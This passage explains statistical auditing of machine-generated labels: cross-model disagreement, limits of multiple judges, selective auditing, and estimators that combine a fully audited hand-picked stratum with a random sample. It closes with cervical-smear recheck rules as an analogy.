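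Disagreement between models is more useful than a model's own uncertainty for finding confident errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose it because a model's own uncertainty fails to flag the errors it makes with confidence. Hamidieh et al., in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five fairly small models on ten tasks with long answers and found that disagreement between models reliably flagged wrong answers that a model repeated consistently. A team can use disagreement to choose labels for review, but it can't treat agreement as proof that the other labels are right.

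Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for expert checks either. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), three judges can replace missing expert labels only under a statistical model, such as one in which their errors are independent given the true answer. The four security agents shared errors, which makes independence doubtful. A random audit doesn't require a model of the judges.

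A stricter aim is to catch nearly all errors before they do harm. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that send as few decisions as possible to experts while keeping the fraction of errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit. In tests on harmful requests, text annotation and data labelling, the methods stayed within the limit with much less human work than the alternatives tested. The number of reviews needed still depends on how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones. In the 100,000-label pipeline, reviewing all 20,000 labels outside the confident stratum would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 errors. Catching 90% would take about 40,000 more reviews if confidence gave no guidance within the confident stratum, whereas estimating the error rate took 1,000 reviews.

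### Auditing hand-picked labels in full

A team can search and count with one budget by giving the hand-picked labels a stratum of their own and auditing all of it. Each of these labels has an inclusion probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1, so it counts only for itself. The auditor samples the rest at random. If the team picks $K$ labels and finds $x$ of them wrong, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{x + (N-K)\,\hat p_{\text{rest}}}{N},$$

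where $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted error rate from the random sample. The hand-picked part has no sampling error, however strange the reasons for picking those labels were. Moderate oversampling, by contrast, still draws the extra labels at random and lets them represent others.

Using 200 of 1,000 audits on hand-picked labels leaves 800 for the random sample, which raises its standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000/800}$, or about 12%. In the pipeline, Neyman allocation's standard error would rise from 0.33 to 0.37 points.

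A successful search recovers some of this loss, because it removes errors from the part the auditor has to estimate. Suppose experts pick 200 suspicious labels from the confident stratum and 60 turn out to be wrong. The other 79,800 confident labels then contain 340 errors instead of 400, and the standard error is 0.36 points, only 7% above the original. On average, the 1,000 reviews find about 103 errors, 62 of them in the confident stratum. Neyman allocation alone finds 52, about three of them in that stratum. The search would fully make up for the lost precision only if about 143 of the 200 labels were wrong, so its main benefit is the errors it finds.

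Mixing hand-picked labels into the random sample would greatly inflate the error estimate. Under the original Neyman allocation, each audited confident label represents 150 confident labels, so the 60 hand-picked errors would count as 9,000, more than four times the number of errors in the whole pipeline.

The team should finalize its list before it sees any results from the random sample, and count every label on the list, including the correct ones. Otherwise the estimate can become biased. Suppose 50 confident errors have the same cause, such as a misread abbreviation, and the auditor checks a random 533 of the 80,000 confident labels. The sample will contain at least one of the 50 in 28% of such audits. If the team then searches for the others and moves all 50 into the hand-picked stratum, it counts 50 errors in those audits and 0 in the rest. The average count is 14, which is 36 too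 low.

A team that discovers a pattern like this should still search for the other errors and correct them. It can estimate the original error total from the random sample as planned, then subtract the number of labels it has corrected to get an unbiased estimate of the number of errors left in the dataset.

### Rechecking negative smears

American laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer must recheck at least 10% of the cases their screeners read as negative, under federal rule 42 CFR 493.1274 (eCFR, *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements*). A negative reading is like an accepted label, since the case would usually get no further review. The recheck must include random cases and cases from patients with a higher than average chance of developing cervical cancer. The laboratory must finish it before reporting those patients' results, so it can correct a missed case in time.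 Inspectors also expect that screeners won't know in advance which slides the laboratory will recheck.

The random cases can show how often screeners miss something, and the high-risk cases make the laboratory more likely to find a missed abnormality. But to estimate the overall rate, the laboratory has to record how it chose each slide. Suppose it has 1,000 negative slides from high-risk patients and 9,000 from others. It rechecks a random 400 from the high-risk group and finds 8 missed abnormalities, and it rechecks a random 600 from the others and finds 3. The 11 missed abnormalities are 1.1% of the rechecked slides. Weighting by group size gives an estimated 20 missed cases among the high-risk patients and 45 among the others, or 0.65% of all negative slides.

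If staff choose some high-risk slides because of a patient's history rather than at random, the laboratory can count the errors in those slides but can't use them to estimate errors in other slides. The same is true of hand-picked labels.

A fixed percentage also gives small laboratories very little information. A laboratory with 500 negative slides has to recheck only 50. If 1% of the 500 contain a missed abnormality, a random sample of 50 would include none of those slides about 60% of the time. With 10,000 negative slides and the same error rate, the laboratory would recheck 1,000 and find about ten errors. The 100,000-label audit covered only 1% of the labels, but that was still 1,000 checks. Precision depends mainly on the number of checks unless the sample is a large part of the whole, so a small laboratory would need to recheck far more than 10% of its slides to learn as much.
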